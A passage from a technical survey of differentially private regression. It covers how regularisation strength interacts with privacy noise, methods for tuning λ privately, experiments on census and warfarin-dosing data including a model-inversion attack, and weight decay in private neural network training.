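The table of cells triples in size with each added predictor, so S and Tandon recommend the basic method only for up to six predictors. For more, they divide the predictors into small blocks that together cover every pair, and they test this version with up to 24 predictors.

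A version called ADA-PROBES adds a quadratic term to the recovered matrix, whose strength depends on the known size of the noise. This is again post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

Cao and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment*, transform the predictors before adding noise. They assume the analyst has public records from the same distribution as the private ones, and at least somewhat more of them than there are predictors. They compute the average of xxᵀ over the public records and use its inverse square root to transform every private x. The transformed predictors are nearly uncorrelated and have similar variances, so the eigenvalues of their average xxᵀ are all close to 1. The analyst scales down any records with very large norms, adds noise to the transformed statistics, solves for the coefficients and transforms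 them back.

The transformation helps in the ridge regression example, where two predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and the smaller eigenvalue is 0.01. Solving the original equations multiplies any noise in Xᵀy by 100 in the weak direction. After the transformation, solving multiplies the noise by about 1, and transforming back multiplies it by 10. The noise matrix is also far less likely to make an eigenvalue negative when the smallest is 1 instead of 0.01. A larger k would also protect the weak direction, but only by pulling the coefficients towards zero. The transformation leaves the least-squares solution unchanged apart from the effect of shortening long records. Its benefit depends on the public records resembling the private ones, and the algorithm has no quadratic term to fall back on if they do not.

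## How strong should the quadratic term be, and can the data be used to choose it?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the analyst fixes the regularisation strength λ before looking at the records. Analysts rarely know a good value in advance, so they try several and keep the one that predicts best. Choosing λ this way can invalidate the privacy guarantee.

### One number with two jobs

In output perturbation, λ prevents overfitting and also limits the sensitivity, which determines the amount of noise. Leaving out constants, the bound on excess risk is smallest at λ = 1/√n without noise and at λ = √(d/(nε)) with it. For n = 3,000 records, d = 14 parameters and ε = 1, these values are 0.018 and 0.068. At ε = 0.1, the second rises to 0.22.

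Chaudhuri and colleagues measured the conflict on census records of 45,220 people. Their logistic regression had 105 parameters and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. A model that always answers "no" is wrong about 25 per cent of the time. The table gives error rates on new records at ε = 0.1.

| λ | No privacy | Objective perturbation | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 15.3% | 82.5% | 53.2% |
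| 0.001 | 17.6% | 23.7% | 43.1% |
| 0.003 | 19.0% | 21.6% | 31.6% |
| 0.01 | 23.2% | 23.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.03 | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.6% |

Without privacy, the best λ is 10⁻⁷. Output perturbation does best at λ = 0.01, which is 100,000 times larger, and its error there is 8.6 percentage points above that of the best non-private model. The stronger regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, accounts for 7.9 of those points, since the model without noise loses that much at λ = 0.01. The noise adds the other 0.7. For objective perturbation at its best λ, regularisation accounts for 3.6 of the 6.3 points lost.

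### Separating the two jobs

*Decoupling Regularization and Privacy in Differentially Private Ridge Regression and ERM* (ICML 2026) uses separate parameters for regularisation and privacy. One is the ordinary ridge term, which the analyst sets for statistical reasons. The other is a "privacy guardrail" that raises the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix XᵀX, so that badly conditioned datasets no longer increase the sensitivity. The paper splits the error into statistical bias, sampling variance and variance from the privacy noise, and uses this split to choose both parameters. It also extends the method from ridge regression to other regularised ERM problems. In its simulations and real-data experiments, using separate parameters gave more accurate models than standard private regression methods.

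A version with one predictor shows why this can help. Suppose the analyst computes

w = (average of xy) / max(average of x², τ),

where the floor τ is a public number. The floor changes nothing if the average of x² is already above it. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, replacing a record changes the numerator by at most 2/n and the denominator by at most 1/n. Since |w| is at most 1/√τ, the sensitivity is at most (2 + 1/√τ)/(τn).

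The 30,000 records from the functional mechanism example have an average x² of 0.69, so a floor of τ = 0.5 introduces no bias. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, while output perturbation with a single λ had a typical error of about 0.017 on the same records.

The analyst still has to choose the floor τ without looking at the records. A floor of 1 would cut the coefficient from 0.57 to 0.39, while a floor of 0.1 would make the noise about seven times larger than a floor of 0.5 would. More predictors make the choice harder. With 14, the smallest eigenvalue of the average xxᵀ is at most 0.07, so a useful floor is likely to bias the model.

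Other methods separate the two jobs differently. After adding noise to the data matrix, S and Tandon first shift its smallest eigenvalue up to zero if it is negative, then add a separate ridge term to reduce the variance. *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments* (2026) applies a public-data transformation like Cao and Zhang's to private ridge regression, so it relies less on λ.

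*Designing for Privacy* keeps a single parameter but derives its best value from the privacy budget. The derivation is for linear regression under PAC Privacy, a different privacy definition that limits how well an attacker can infer data drawn from a given distribution.

### Why ordinary tuning breaks the guarantee

Analysts typically choose λ by fitting the model with several values and comparing the fits on a validation set, as *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) describes. The privacy proof for output perturbation assumes that λ is the same for both neighbouring datasets. But if λ depends on the records, one person's record can change it, which changes both the model and the amount of noise.

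Suppose the clinic has 1,000 training doses that add up to 205, and it chooses between λ = 0.05 and λ = 2. Before noise, the regularised average is 0.2 with the first and 0.1025 with the second. The clinic tests both on 100 other patients, and 0.2 fits better if their doses average more than about 0.151. When the average is very close to that threshold, a single validation patient decides which λ wins. The clinic then publishes the winning average with the noise prescribed for ε = 1, which has an average size of 0.002 or less. Anyone who sees a number near 0.2 knows that λ = 0.05 won and can draw conclusions about that patient. Changing that patient's dose can change the probability of such an output by a factor of about e⁹⁷, so the real ε is about 97.

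Making each fit private does not solve the problem if the analyst publishes the best one. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, point out that the best of K results, each ε-differentially private, is in general only Kε-differentially private. Suppose each run gets a low score with probability 3/4 on one dataset and 1/4 on its neighbour, as in randomised response, so that ε = ln 3. The best of ten independent runs is low only if all ten are low, which has a probability of 5.6 per cent on the first dataset and about one in a million on the second. The ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so ε is about 11 for the published result, compared with 1.1 for a single run.

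The list of candidate values can leak information too. Chaudhuri and colleagues require the analyst to choose it without using the private records, and the random search in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) also draws from a predefined grid.

### Choosing λ without the private records

Calculating λ from n, d and ε uses none of the privacy budget, because all three are public when neighbouring datasets have the same size. Wu and colleagues used λ ≈ √(d/(nε)), assuming that the best model has length at most 1. In their warfarin-dosing experiments, this worked better at small ε than tuning λ on the data.

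The formula can also be far off. For the census data at ε = 0.1 it gives 0.16, but the best value for output perturbation was 0.01, and at 0.03 the model was already hardly better than always answering "no". This is probably because a good model for these data has long coefficient vectors, while the formula assumes a length of 1.

Another option, suggested by Chaudhuri and colleagues, is to validate on public records from the same distribution, so that the choice does not use the private records at all. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) instead tunes small proxy models and transfers the settings to a larger one by a rule that depends only on the privacy parameters and the architectures. The transfer adds no privacy loss, but the analyst has to count the loss from any proxy runs that use private records.

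### Splitting the records

When no public data exist, the analyst must use part of the privacy budget or part of the data to choose λ. To choose among m candidate values, Chaudhuri and colleagues divide the records into m + 1 equal portions. They train a private model on each of the first m portions, using a different λ for each, and count each model's mistakes zᵢ on the last portion. The exponential mechanism then picks model i with probability proportional to exp(−εzᵢ/2). Each record belongs to only one portion, so the whole procedure is ε-differentially private.

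With probability 1 − η, the chosen model makes at most 2 ln(m/η)/ε more validation mistakes than the best one. For m = 5 candidates, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that is 92 mistakes. This hardly matters with 25,000 validation records, but splitting the census data into six equal portions would leave only about 7,500 records in each, and each model would train on just one portion. Chaudhuri and colleagues judged the census data too small for private tuning and instead tested the procedure on network-connection records, with 60,000 to 120,000 training records for each of five values.

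Wu and colleagues combined eight values of λ with three limits on the model's length, which left only about 120 of their 3,000 records for each of the 24 candidates. For length limits up to 1, their formula selects each model with probability proportional to exp(−Lε/2), where L is the validation loss, which they define as an average over records. At ε = 0.3, a model is only 16 per cent more likely to be selected than one whose average loss is higher by 1. If they implemented the formula as written, they chose λ almost at random.

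A shorter list of candidates would help. The risk bound rises by only 25 per cent when λ is wrong by a factor of two, so candidates can be a factor of four apart. Three values, 0.014, 0.055 and 0.22, would then cover the range from 0.007 to 0.44.

### Using stability to compare candidates

In *A Stability-based Validation Procedure for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2013), Chaudhuri and Vinterbo found a way to train every candidate on all the training records. They fix the random noise and consider what happens when one training record changes. In output perturbation, the noisy models for neighbouring datasets then differ by exactly the distance between the two minimisers, which is at most 2/(λn) for a 1-Lipschitz loss. If the validation loss is also 1-Lipschitz, each candidate's validation score changes by at most the same amount. The same bound holds for objective perturbation.

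The analyst adds noise to the scores, picks the λ with the highest noisy score, and trains a new model with that λ and fresh noise. The candidate models stay secret. The selection and the final training each use part of the privacy budget, say half, and neither part depends on the number of candidates.

The quadratic term's stability now protects the choice of λ, but the smallest candidate λ determines how much noise all the scores need. In one of Chaudhuri and Vinterbo's experiments, the candidates ranged from 0.001 to 1 and there were about 15,200 training records. At a total ε of 1, their formula adds noise with an average size of 0.53 to scores that lie between −1 and 0, so the choice is close to random. Without 0.001, the smallest candidate would be 0.112 and the average noise would fall to 0.005.

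This may explain their mixed results. The procedure ranked cases better than splitting the records or the budget did. But on the simulated telescope data it beat a randomly chosen λ only for ε above 1, and on the census data the random choice ranked cases better. The procedure's predicted probabilities had a lower squared error than those of every other private method at every ε, and the noise in the scores does not explain this.

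### Running a random number of trials

Liu and Talwar's method works for any private training algorithm and does not use stability. In each trial the analyst draws a λ at random from the list, trains an ε-differentially private model and scores it. After each trial the analyst stops with probability γ. On stopping, the analyst publishes the model with the highest score.

The privacy proof is short if no two scores are equal. Let f be the probability density of a particular result in one trial, and let s be the probability that a trial scores higher than that result. The analyst publishes this result if one of the trials produces it and all the others score lower. Summing over the possible numbers of trials gives the density

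γf / (γ + (1 − γ)s)².

Replacing one record changes f and s each by a factor of at most e^ε. Since s is squared, it contributes at most e^(2ε), so the total privacy loss is at most 3ε, however many trials the analyst runs. A fixed number of trials does not give this guarantee, because the factors multiply.

If the analyst knows a target score in advance and stops at the first model that reaches it, the density is f divided by the probability of reaching the target, and the privacy loss is only 2ε. Liu and Talwar also proved that methods of this kind cannot avoid a factor of about two. Papernot and Steinke (2022) came arbitrarily close to 2ε without a known target by drawing the number of trials from a different distribution, which lowers the exponent in the formula from 2 to nearly 1.

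The validation records need protection as well, because the scores depend on them. With 10,000 validation records, changing one record alters the accuracy by at most 0.0001, so adding Laplace noise of scale 0.001 to each score limits the privacy loss for those records to 0.1 per trial.

The table compares the methods for ten candidate values and a total ε of 1. The last column gives the length of the noise in output perturbation for the same λ, relative to its length when λ is fixed in advance. It leaves out the validation records.

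| Method | Training records per run | ε per run | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ fixed in advance | all | 1 | 1 |
| Train all ten and publish the best | all | 0.1 | 10 |
| Split the records | a tenth | 1 | 10 |
| Stability-based validation | all | 0.5 | 2 |
| Random number of trials, 3ε version | all | 0.33 | 3 |
| Random number of trials, close to 2ε | all | just under 0.5 | just over 2 |

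Random trials use more computing time instead of more data. With Liu and Talwar's stopping rule and K candidates, keeping the chance of never trying the best λ at η requires an expected (K − 1)(1/η − 1) trials, a formula that also appears in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025). For ten candidates and a 5 per cent chance of missing the best, that is 171 trials on average, compared with ten for trying each value once. This is practical for ridge regression but takes a lot of computation for a large neural network.

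### Tuning λ and ε together

These methods need the same ε for every candidate. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, so an analyst can search over λ and ε at once. Their algorithm first draws one random non-negative integer k. It then runs each candidate i with probability exp(−εᵢk), drops the others, and publishes the best result. If candidate i wins, the privacy guarantee is 2εᵢ + ε′, where ε′ is a small number that the analyst chooses and that sets the distribution of k.

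Candidates with a larger ε don't add to the privacy loss unless they are selected. For example, if the analyst tries ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 and selects the first, the privacy loss is 0.2 + ε′. The scoring rule has to favour small values of ε, or the less noisy model will usually be selected. Before the search, the analyst can guarantee only that the loss will be at most 2 + ε′, the value for ε = 1.

A small ε′ requires many runs. Suppose one candidate reaches the desired quality in half of its runs, and the analyst wants a 90 per cent chance of publishing a result at least that good. With ε′ = εᵢ, the published upper bound is 120 runs of that candidate, and the total privacy loss is 3εᵢ. With ε′ = εᵢ/2, the bound is about 2,400 runs. With ε′ = εᵢ/10, it exceeds 10¹³, so a total privacy loss very close to 2εᵢ is impractical with this guarantee.

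### Counting the cost

Researchers often leave the privacy loss from tuning out of their results. Chaudhuri and colleagues chose λ for their census comparison from the error rates, so the 21.6 per cent for objective perturbation does not account for the privacy lost in choosing it. Chaudhuri and Vinterbo observed in 2013 that most earlier experiments either assumed a good value or used a heuristic to pick one. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) still described accounting for this loss as something researchers should "ideally" do.

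Some recent work accounts for the privacy loss from tuning. *Differentially Private Preconditioned Power Iteration Method for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses Papernot and Steinke's method of running a random number of trials and includes the privacy loss in its overall guarantee. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) estimates that such a search can use as little as two to three times the privacy budget of a single run.

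Noisy gradient descent needs a step size, a batch size, a number of steps and a limit on gradient length, and tuning these uses some of the privacy budget. Redberg and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer objective perturbation for linear and logistic regression.

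## Which use gives more accurate private models in experiments?

Output and objective perturbation, whose privacy proofs need the quadratic term, were clearly more accurate than the functional mechanism in a test on about 3,000 patients. On hundreds of thousands of census records, however, the functional mechanism was almost as accurate as a non-private model. This contrast is mostly due to dataset size. It is harder to tell how much the quadratic term contributed, because the methods also differ in how much noise they add and how the researchers set λ.

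### Census records

Zhang and colleagues tested the functional mechanism on 370,000 census records from the United States and 190,000 from Brazil. They predicted each person's annual income from up to 13 other attributes, such as age, education and family size. They varied ε from 0.1 to 3.2 in some tests and held it at 0.8 in the others. Each result is an average over 50 rounds of five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the records and tests on the rest.

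For linear regression at ε = 0.8, the private model's mean squared error was almost identical to that of ordinary least squares, whatever the number of attributes. It hardly changed until only a tenth of the records were left, and it rose slowly as ε fell. For logistic regression, there was a visible gap between the private and non-private models, which shrank quickly with more records.

Zhang and colleagues compared the functional mechanism with two other private methods, both of which build a noisy synthetic dataset and fit an ordinary regression to it. One counts the records in each cell of a grid and adds noise to the counts. With more attributes, the grid has to be coarser, and the regression gets worse. The functional mechanism beat both methods in every test. The tests did not include output or objective perturbation, so they don't show whether the functional mechanism is more accurate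 than either.

### Warfarin doses

The right dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can differ tenfold between patients. Too low a dose risks a stroke, and too high a dose risks severe bleeding. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, used the functional mechanism to train linear models that predict the dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, medical history and variants of two genes. They trained the models on 2,644 patients and tested them on 853.

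A simulated clinical trial tested private models for choosing starting doses of warfarin. A model of how the body responds to the drug predicted each simulated patient's blood clotting over 90 days, with the usual dose adjustments. For ε up to 5, patients whose starting dose came from a private model had more strokes, bleeding and deaths than patients who all started on the same fixed dose, with up to 1.26 times the risk. The fixed dose uses no patient data, so these private models were worse than no model. The private models seemed to help only at ε = 20 and above, which offers little privacy.

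Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same data, which they describe as about 3,000 patients with 14 features, and added output perturbation. At ε = 0.2, the mean squared error was 22.57 for the functional mechanism and 1.82 for output perturbation with the best parameters. They searched for those parameters on the private data without counting the privacy loss, so 1.82 is a best case. The version that calculates λ from n, d and ε alone was never more than 0.1 worse, and it gave accurate models even at ε = 0.1. The versions that chose λ privately from the data were accurate from ε = 0.3, while the functional mechanism needed an ε of at least 5 for comparable accuracy.

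Objective perturbation also came within 0.1 of output perturbation. Theory generally favours objective perturbation, but the two should be close on these data. Objective perturbation gains from curvature in the average loss, and with 14 features and rows of length at most 1, that curvature averages at most 2/14 = 0.14 per direction, whereas λ is already about 0.2 at ε = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues do not state the unit of the error. If it is milligrams per day, 1.82 corresponds to a typical error of 1.35 mg a day, or 9.4 mg a week. This would roughly match the average error of 10 to 11 mg a week that *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* reports for non-private linear models. The functional mechanism's typical error would be 4.75 mg a day, close to the 5 mg that the simulated trial uses as its reference dose.

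### Why the functional mechanism succeeded on one dataset and failed on the other

The functional mechanism adds the same amount of noise regardless of the number of records, so the noise can be negligible for 300,000 people and overwhelming for 3,000. The table compares the eigenvalues of XᵀX with those of the noise matrix. The data column assumes the best case, where every row has length 1 and the rows are spread evenly over all directions.

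| Dataset | Training records | Predictors | ε | Average eigenvalue of the data, at most | Typical smallest eigenvalue of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | 296,000 | 13 | 0.8 | 22,800 | −5,000 |
| US census, a tenth of the records | 29,600 | 10 | 0.8 | 3,000 | −2,700 |
| Warfarin | 2,644 | 14 | 20 | 190 | −240 |
| Warfarin | 2,644 | 14 | 5 | 190 | −950 |
| Warfarin | 2,644 | 14 | 0.2 | 190 | −23,800 |

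The two studies agree well on this measure. Zhang and colleagues' results became unstable with a tenth of the records, and Fredrikson and colleagues' models began to help at ε = 20. Data and noise are about equal in both cases. The warfarin data would need an ε of about 100 to have the same advantage over the noise as the full census data had at ε = 0.8.

Wu and colleagues also limit the length of output perturbation's solution to R before adding noise, but the functional mechanism's coefficients have no limit and can become huge.

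Output perturbation was more accurate even though it regularised less. At ε = 0.2, Zhang and colleagues' rule of four standard deviations gives a k of about 12,700, which corresponds to a λ of about 9, while output perturbation used a λ of 0.15. The rule's k still falls short of the 23,800 needed to offset the noise. A k ten times larger would have produced a coefficient vector of length about 0.05 and nearly the same prediction for every patient. Such a model is of little use, but it avoids the extreme predictions that noisy coefficients can cause. Part of the gap between 22.57 and 1.82 may therefore come from the rule for k rather than the functional mechanism itself.

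### Does the reported accuracy fit the noise?

Wu and colleagues' formula for output perturbation implies more noise than their results suggest. With R = 1, n = 3,000, d = 14 and ε = 0.1, the version with calculated parameters has a λ of 0.216, and each unit of the noise distribution has size

(12R + 8)/(λnε) = 20/64.8 = 0.31.

The mean length of the noise vector is 14 times this, or 4.3, while the solution it is added to has length at most 1. For a patient whose feature vector has length 1, the noise typically moves the prediction by 1.2. Every dose is scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so always predicting 0 would give an error of at most 1. If doses ran from 1 to 15 mg a day, the noise alone would add about 70 to the mean squared error. The smaller sensitivity bound that the proofs allow, (4R + 4)/(λn), would still give a mean length of 1.7.

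Shorter feature vectors would reduce the effect of the noise on predictions, to about 0.2 for vectors of length 0.05. But the data would then supply a curvature of at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 against a λ of 0.216, so the coefficients would shrink to about 2 per cent of their non-private values and the model would predict almost the same dose for everyone. Such a model would reveal almost nothing about a patient's genes, but Wu and colleagues found that their models revealed a good deal. They also followed Fredrikson and colleagues in scaling each row "into the unit sphere", which suggests lengths nearer 1 than 0.05.

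The results for private tuning are even harder to explain. Each candidate model gets only about 120 patients, and in one experiment at ε = 0.5, Wu and colleagues used a tenth of these, or about 12. Even the most favourable candidate, with R = 0.25 and λ = 0.256, would need noise of mean length 100, yet the reported mean squared error was 5.05.

The noise for the best-case version is more plausible. With R = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, both within the range that Wu and colleagues searched, the noise at ε = 0.2 has a mean length of 0.5 and moves a typical prediction by 0.14. But the noise for the version with calculated parameters is six times as long at the same ε, so that version should not have come within 0.1 of the best case.

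The paper links no code, and its description of the scaling does not resolve the conflict. The code may have added less noise than the formula requires, which would make the models less private than stated, or the paper may omit a step. Until someone reproduces the experiment with published code, the figures for ε = 0.1 and for private tuning are weak evidence. The functional mechanism's failure on these data is much better supported, because Fredrikson and colleagues found it independently and it is what we would expect from noise of that size.

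### More accurate models reveal more about genes

Fredrikson and colleagues also introduced an attack called model inversion, which uses a dosing model to guess a patient's genes. The attacker knows the model, the patient's stable dose and background, how common each gene variant is and how large the model's errors usually are. For each possible variant, the attacker computes the dose the model would predict and checks how close it is to the patient's actual dose.

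For example, suppose the model predicts 6 mg a day if the patient has variant G/G of the gene VKORC1, 5 mg for A/G and 3.5 mg for A/A. Its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.35 mg, and the three variants are equally common. If the patient takes 3.4 mg, the probabilities of G/G, A/G and A/A are about 9, 30 and 60 per cent, so the attacker guesses A/A.

Always guessing the most common variant of VKORC1 is right about 36 per cent of the time. The attack was right up to 58 per cent of the time with a non-private model. Wu and colleagues found that at ε = 0.2 it was right 35 per cent of the time against the functional mechanism and 45 per cent against output perturbation with the best parameters. The functional mechanism thus protected genes only because its model contained nothing useful about them.

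Wu and colleagues explain that differential privacy is a property of the learning process, while model inversion exploits the trained model. If the best possible model links genes to doses, any private method that gets closer to that model makes the attack more effective. More data has the same effect. With private tuning at ε = 0.5, raising the share of training data from 10 to 90 per cent cut the error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attack's success from 36 to 40 per cent. Wu and colleagues warn that strong differential privacy does not protect a patient from everything that can be inferred from a useful model.

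Most of this leak comes from a biological fact that holds for everyone, so the attack also works on people who were not in the training data. For VKORC1 and a non-private model, Fredrikson and colleagues found the attack only 3 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on others. Differential privacy can limit only this difference, and they could not detect any difference for private linear regression with ε up to 1. A patient who refuses to take part in the study is almost as exposed to the attack as one who agrees. Regularisation matters here only through accuracy, because a λ strong enough to stop the attack would also remove the genetic information that makes the model useful.

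### Classification

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested output and objective perturbation on two tasks. One was predicting who earns more than $50,000, and the other was detecting denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic. The data for the second task had 70,000 network connections with 119 features. The classifiers were logistic regression and a support vector machine with the smoothed Huber loss. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.1, each for the λ with the lowest error.

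| Task and model | No privacy | Objective perturbation | Output perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 15.3% | 21.6% | 24.0% |
| Income, support vector machine | 15.2% | 20.5% | 23.8% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | 0.16% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Network attacks, support vector machine | 0.13% | 0.64% | 0.92% |

Objective perturbation was more accurate than output perturbation in all four cases. It was also more accurate when Chaudhuri and colleagues chose λ privately on the network data, at ε = 0.01 and 0.05. A model that always answers "no" is wrong about 25 per cent of the time on the income task and about 20 per cent on the network task.

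The choice of λ mattered more than the choice of method. For logistic regression on the network data, output perturbation had an error of 35.2 per cent at λ = 0.0003 and 3.0 per cent at λ = 0.01, with the same privacy guarantee. The larger λ makes the noise about 32 times smaller. Without privacy, the same change raised the error from 0.4 to 3.3 per cent, so almost all of output perturbation's error at λ = 0.01 comes from shrinking the weights towards zero.

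Objective perturbation adds much more noise when λ is just large enough for the algorithm to leave it unchanged, which produces one odd result. For the support vector machine on the network data, the error was 1.9 per cent at λ = 0.00001 but 18.3 per cent at λ = 0.0003. The algorithm raises the smaller λ to about 0.0006 and keeps half of the privacy budget of ε = 0.1 for the noise. It leaves the larger λ unchanged, with only about 0.002 of the budget for the noise.

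### Later comparisons and the role of the quadratic term

In *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* (2023), Tasnim, Mohammadi and colleagues compared the functional mechanism with objective perturbation. Their own version of the functional mechanism adds Gaussian noise and scales it separately for linear and quadratic coefficients, using sensitivities that do not grow with the number of features. They report that it was more accurate than the original functional mechanism, objective perturbation and noisy gradient descent on synthetic and real data. But their method allows a small δ, while the original functional mechanism and the objective perturbation they tested do not, so some of the gain may come from the weaker guarantee. They included the stricter methods partly to measure this effect. Still, the result suggests that the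 functional mechanism did poorly on warfarin in large part because its noise scale is larger than necessary.

Other comparisons cover only some of the methods. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation* (2017) tests output perturbation, objective perturbation and input perturbation, which adds noise to the records before training, but leaves out the functional mechanism. Input perturbation approximates objective perturbation with Gaussian noise, and in linear regression its error approached that of the non-private model as the number of records grew. *On Privately Estimating a Single Parameter* (2025) uses objective perturbation and output perturbation of the regularised minimiser as baselines, and calls output perturbation "naive". Its own methods aim to match the noise to the sensitivity at the actual dataset instead of the worst-case sensitivity.

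Private regression can also work without the quadratic term. In *Adapting to Noise Tails in Private Linear Regression*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use noisy gradient descent on the Huber loss with no strongly convex penalty, and prove nearly optimal error rates when the noise in the outcomes has light tails. They note that Chaudhuri and colleagues' objective perturbation does not apply to their problem, partly because it requires such a penalty.

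Comparing two algorithms cannot isolate the effect of the quadratic term, because the noise changes with the algorithm. Varying λ within one algorithm comes closer to isolating it. Chaudhuri and colleagues did this for output perturbation, where the privacy proof requires the term, and Wang did it on a small car dataset for noisy least squares, where privacy does not depend on the term. In both cases, removing the term or making it very small greatly reduced accuracy. But a strong quadratic term also pushes a model towards predicting the same thing for everyone, and this alone can make the model seem accurate, as it did for the car model and for the income classifiers at λ = 0.03. Only the network data show a large gain that a constant prediction cannot explain.

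## Does the quadratic term still give stability and privacy in neural networks?

The proofs so far do not extend to neural networks, because they need a convex loss and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Private training of neural networks instead limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise at every step, and its standard guarantee is the same with or without the quadratic term. The term still matters for privacy when the analyst trains a convex model with noisy steps and publishes only the final result, or when the analyst trains only the last layer of a network.

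### Where the stability proof breaks

The smallest network with a hidden layer has two weights, a and b, and predicts abx. Suppose every x and every y is 1 or −1, and let p be the average of xy. With the squared loss, the regularised objective is

a²b² − 2p·ab + 1 + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

If y = x for every record, then p = 1. With λ = 0.1, the objective has two minimisers, one with both weights equal to 0.975 and the other with both equal to −0.975. They are 2.76 apart and have the same objective value.

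The first step of the exchange proof uses only the Lipschitz condition, so it still holds here within any bounded range of weights. The second step fails because it relies on strong convexity. At a distance of r = 2.76, strong convexity would require the objective values to differ by at least (λ/2)r² = 0.38, but the difference is zero.

The two minimisers make identical predictions, so this symmetry does not make the loss unstable. But the noise in output perturbation has to mask the distance between their parameters. Even if the solver always finds the positive solution, changing one record can move that solution further than the convex theory allows. When p is λ/2, both weights are 0. If one record changes and p rises by 2/n, both weights become √(2/n), so the model moves by 2/√n, whereas the convex bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

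The proof still fails with a larger λ. For p = 1, the objective curves downwards at a = b = 0 unless λ is at least 2. At λ = 2, the minimiser has ab = 1 − λ/2 = 0, so the network predicts 0 for every record. Even λ = 2 does not make the objective convex everywhere, because convexity at a = b = 2 requires λ to be at least 6.

### Weight decay

In neural networks the quadratic term usually takes the form of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. For gradient descent with step size η, the update is

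w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L_S(w).

This is the same as adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the objective. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000. A weight that receives no gradient from the data would lose 63 per cent of its value over 100,000 steps.

Adding the quadratic term to the objective differs from shrinking the weights directly when the optimiser is Adam, a popular method that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If the term is in the objective, Adam divides the term's gradient too, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW, a variant Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in 2017, shrinks the weights directly, without this division.

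Networks can predict well without weight decay. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors trained an image classifier on small photographs in ten categories. Its accuracy on new images was about 86 per cent both with and without weight decay. The same kind of network also fitted the training images perfectly when the researchers replaced every label with a random one, and several networks did so even with weight decay.

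Such training can be very unstable when the labels are random. A network that has memorised them classifies every training image correctly but misclassifies 90 per cent of new ones. By Bousquet and Elisseeff's identity, training on a record therefore lowers the chance of misclassifying that record by 90 percentage points on average. Weight decay at the usual strengths does not prevent this.

Weight decay may help for reasons unrelated to the classical theory. Francesco D'Angelo and co-authors argue in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024) that it helps by changing how training proceeds. In large language models, they found that it lowered the training loss, whereas the classical trade-off assumes that a regulariser raises it.

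### Private stochastic gradient descent

Abadi and co-authors introduced the standard method for training private networks in 2016, and Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, gives a compact description. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, including each record with a fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each record in the batch, and scale any gradient longer than a limit C down to length C. This is called clipping.
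3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate.
4. Move the weights in the opposite direction to this noisy sum.

Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, whatever the loss function, so the noise makes each step private even when the loss is not convex. A composition theorem then bounds the total privacy loss over all steps, taking into account that each record is used in only some of them.

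This proof does not use weight decay, because the shrinkage depends only on λ and the current weights, which come from earlier noisy steps, so it is post-processing. Chooi, Cong and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *DP-AdamW* to show that a private version of AdamW has the same guarantee as private stochastic gradient descent. An analyst could set λ to zero, or change it during training after looking at the noisy weights, without weakening the guarantee. For privacy, weight decay is as heuristic here as the quadratic term is in the functional mechanism.

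Some programs add the quadratic term to each record's loss before clipping. This is also private, but clipping then weakens the weight decay. If a record's gradient is ten times as long as the clipping threshold, clipping reduces that record's share of the decay to a tenth.

Chooi and colleagues report higher accuracy for private AdamW than for private Adam. The table gives accuracy on new data for classifying small photographs and for deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

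| Task and optimiser | ε ≈ 1 | ε ≈ 3 | ε ≈ 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, private Adam | 51.9% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| Photographs, private AdamW | 52.6% | 59.3% | 63.3% |
| Questions, private Adam | 58.0% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| Questions, private AdamW | 77.8% | 79.3% | 80.0% |

They suggest that smaller weights keep more gradients below the clipping limit, which would preserve more of the signal. The comparison does not show that weight decay caused the gains, because the table for photographs includes results from an earlier paper. Private AdamW with λ = 0 is the same algorithm as private Adam, so a controlled test would change only λ. The gain of almost 20 points on questions is large enough that differences in setup could explain part of it.

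Their accuracy theory does not explain the gains either. They claim that the average gradient of the original loss goes to zero as training continues, but their proof drops a factor of 1/η when rearranging the last inequality. With that factor restored, the weight-decay term in the bound does not vanish. This makes sense because a fixed λ keeps pulling the weights away from the minimiser of the original loss.

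### Publishing only the final model

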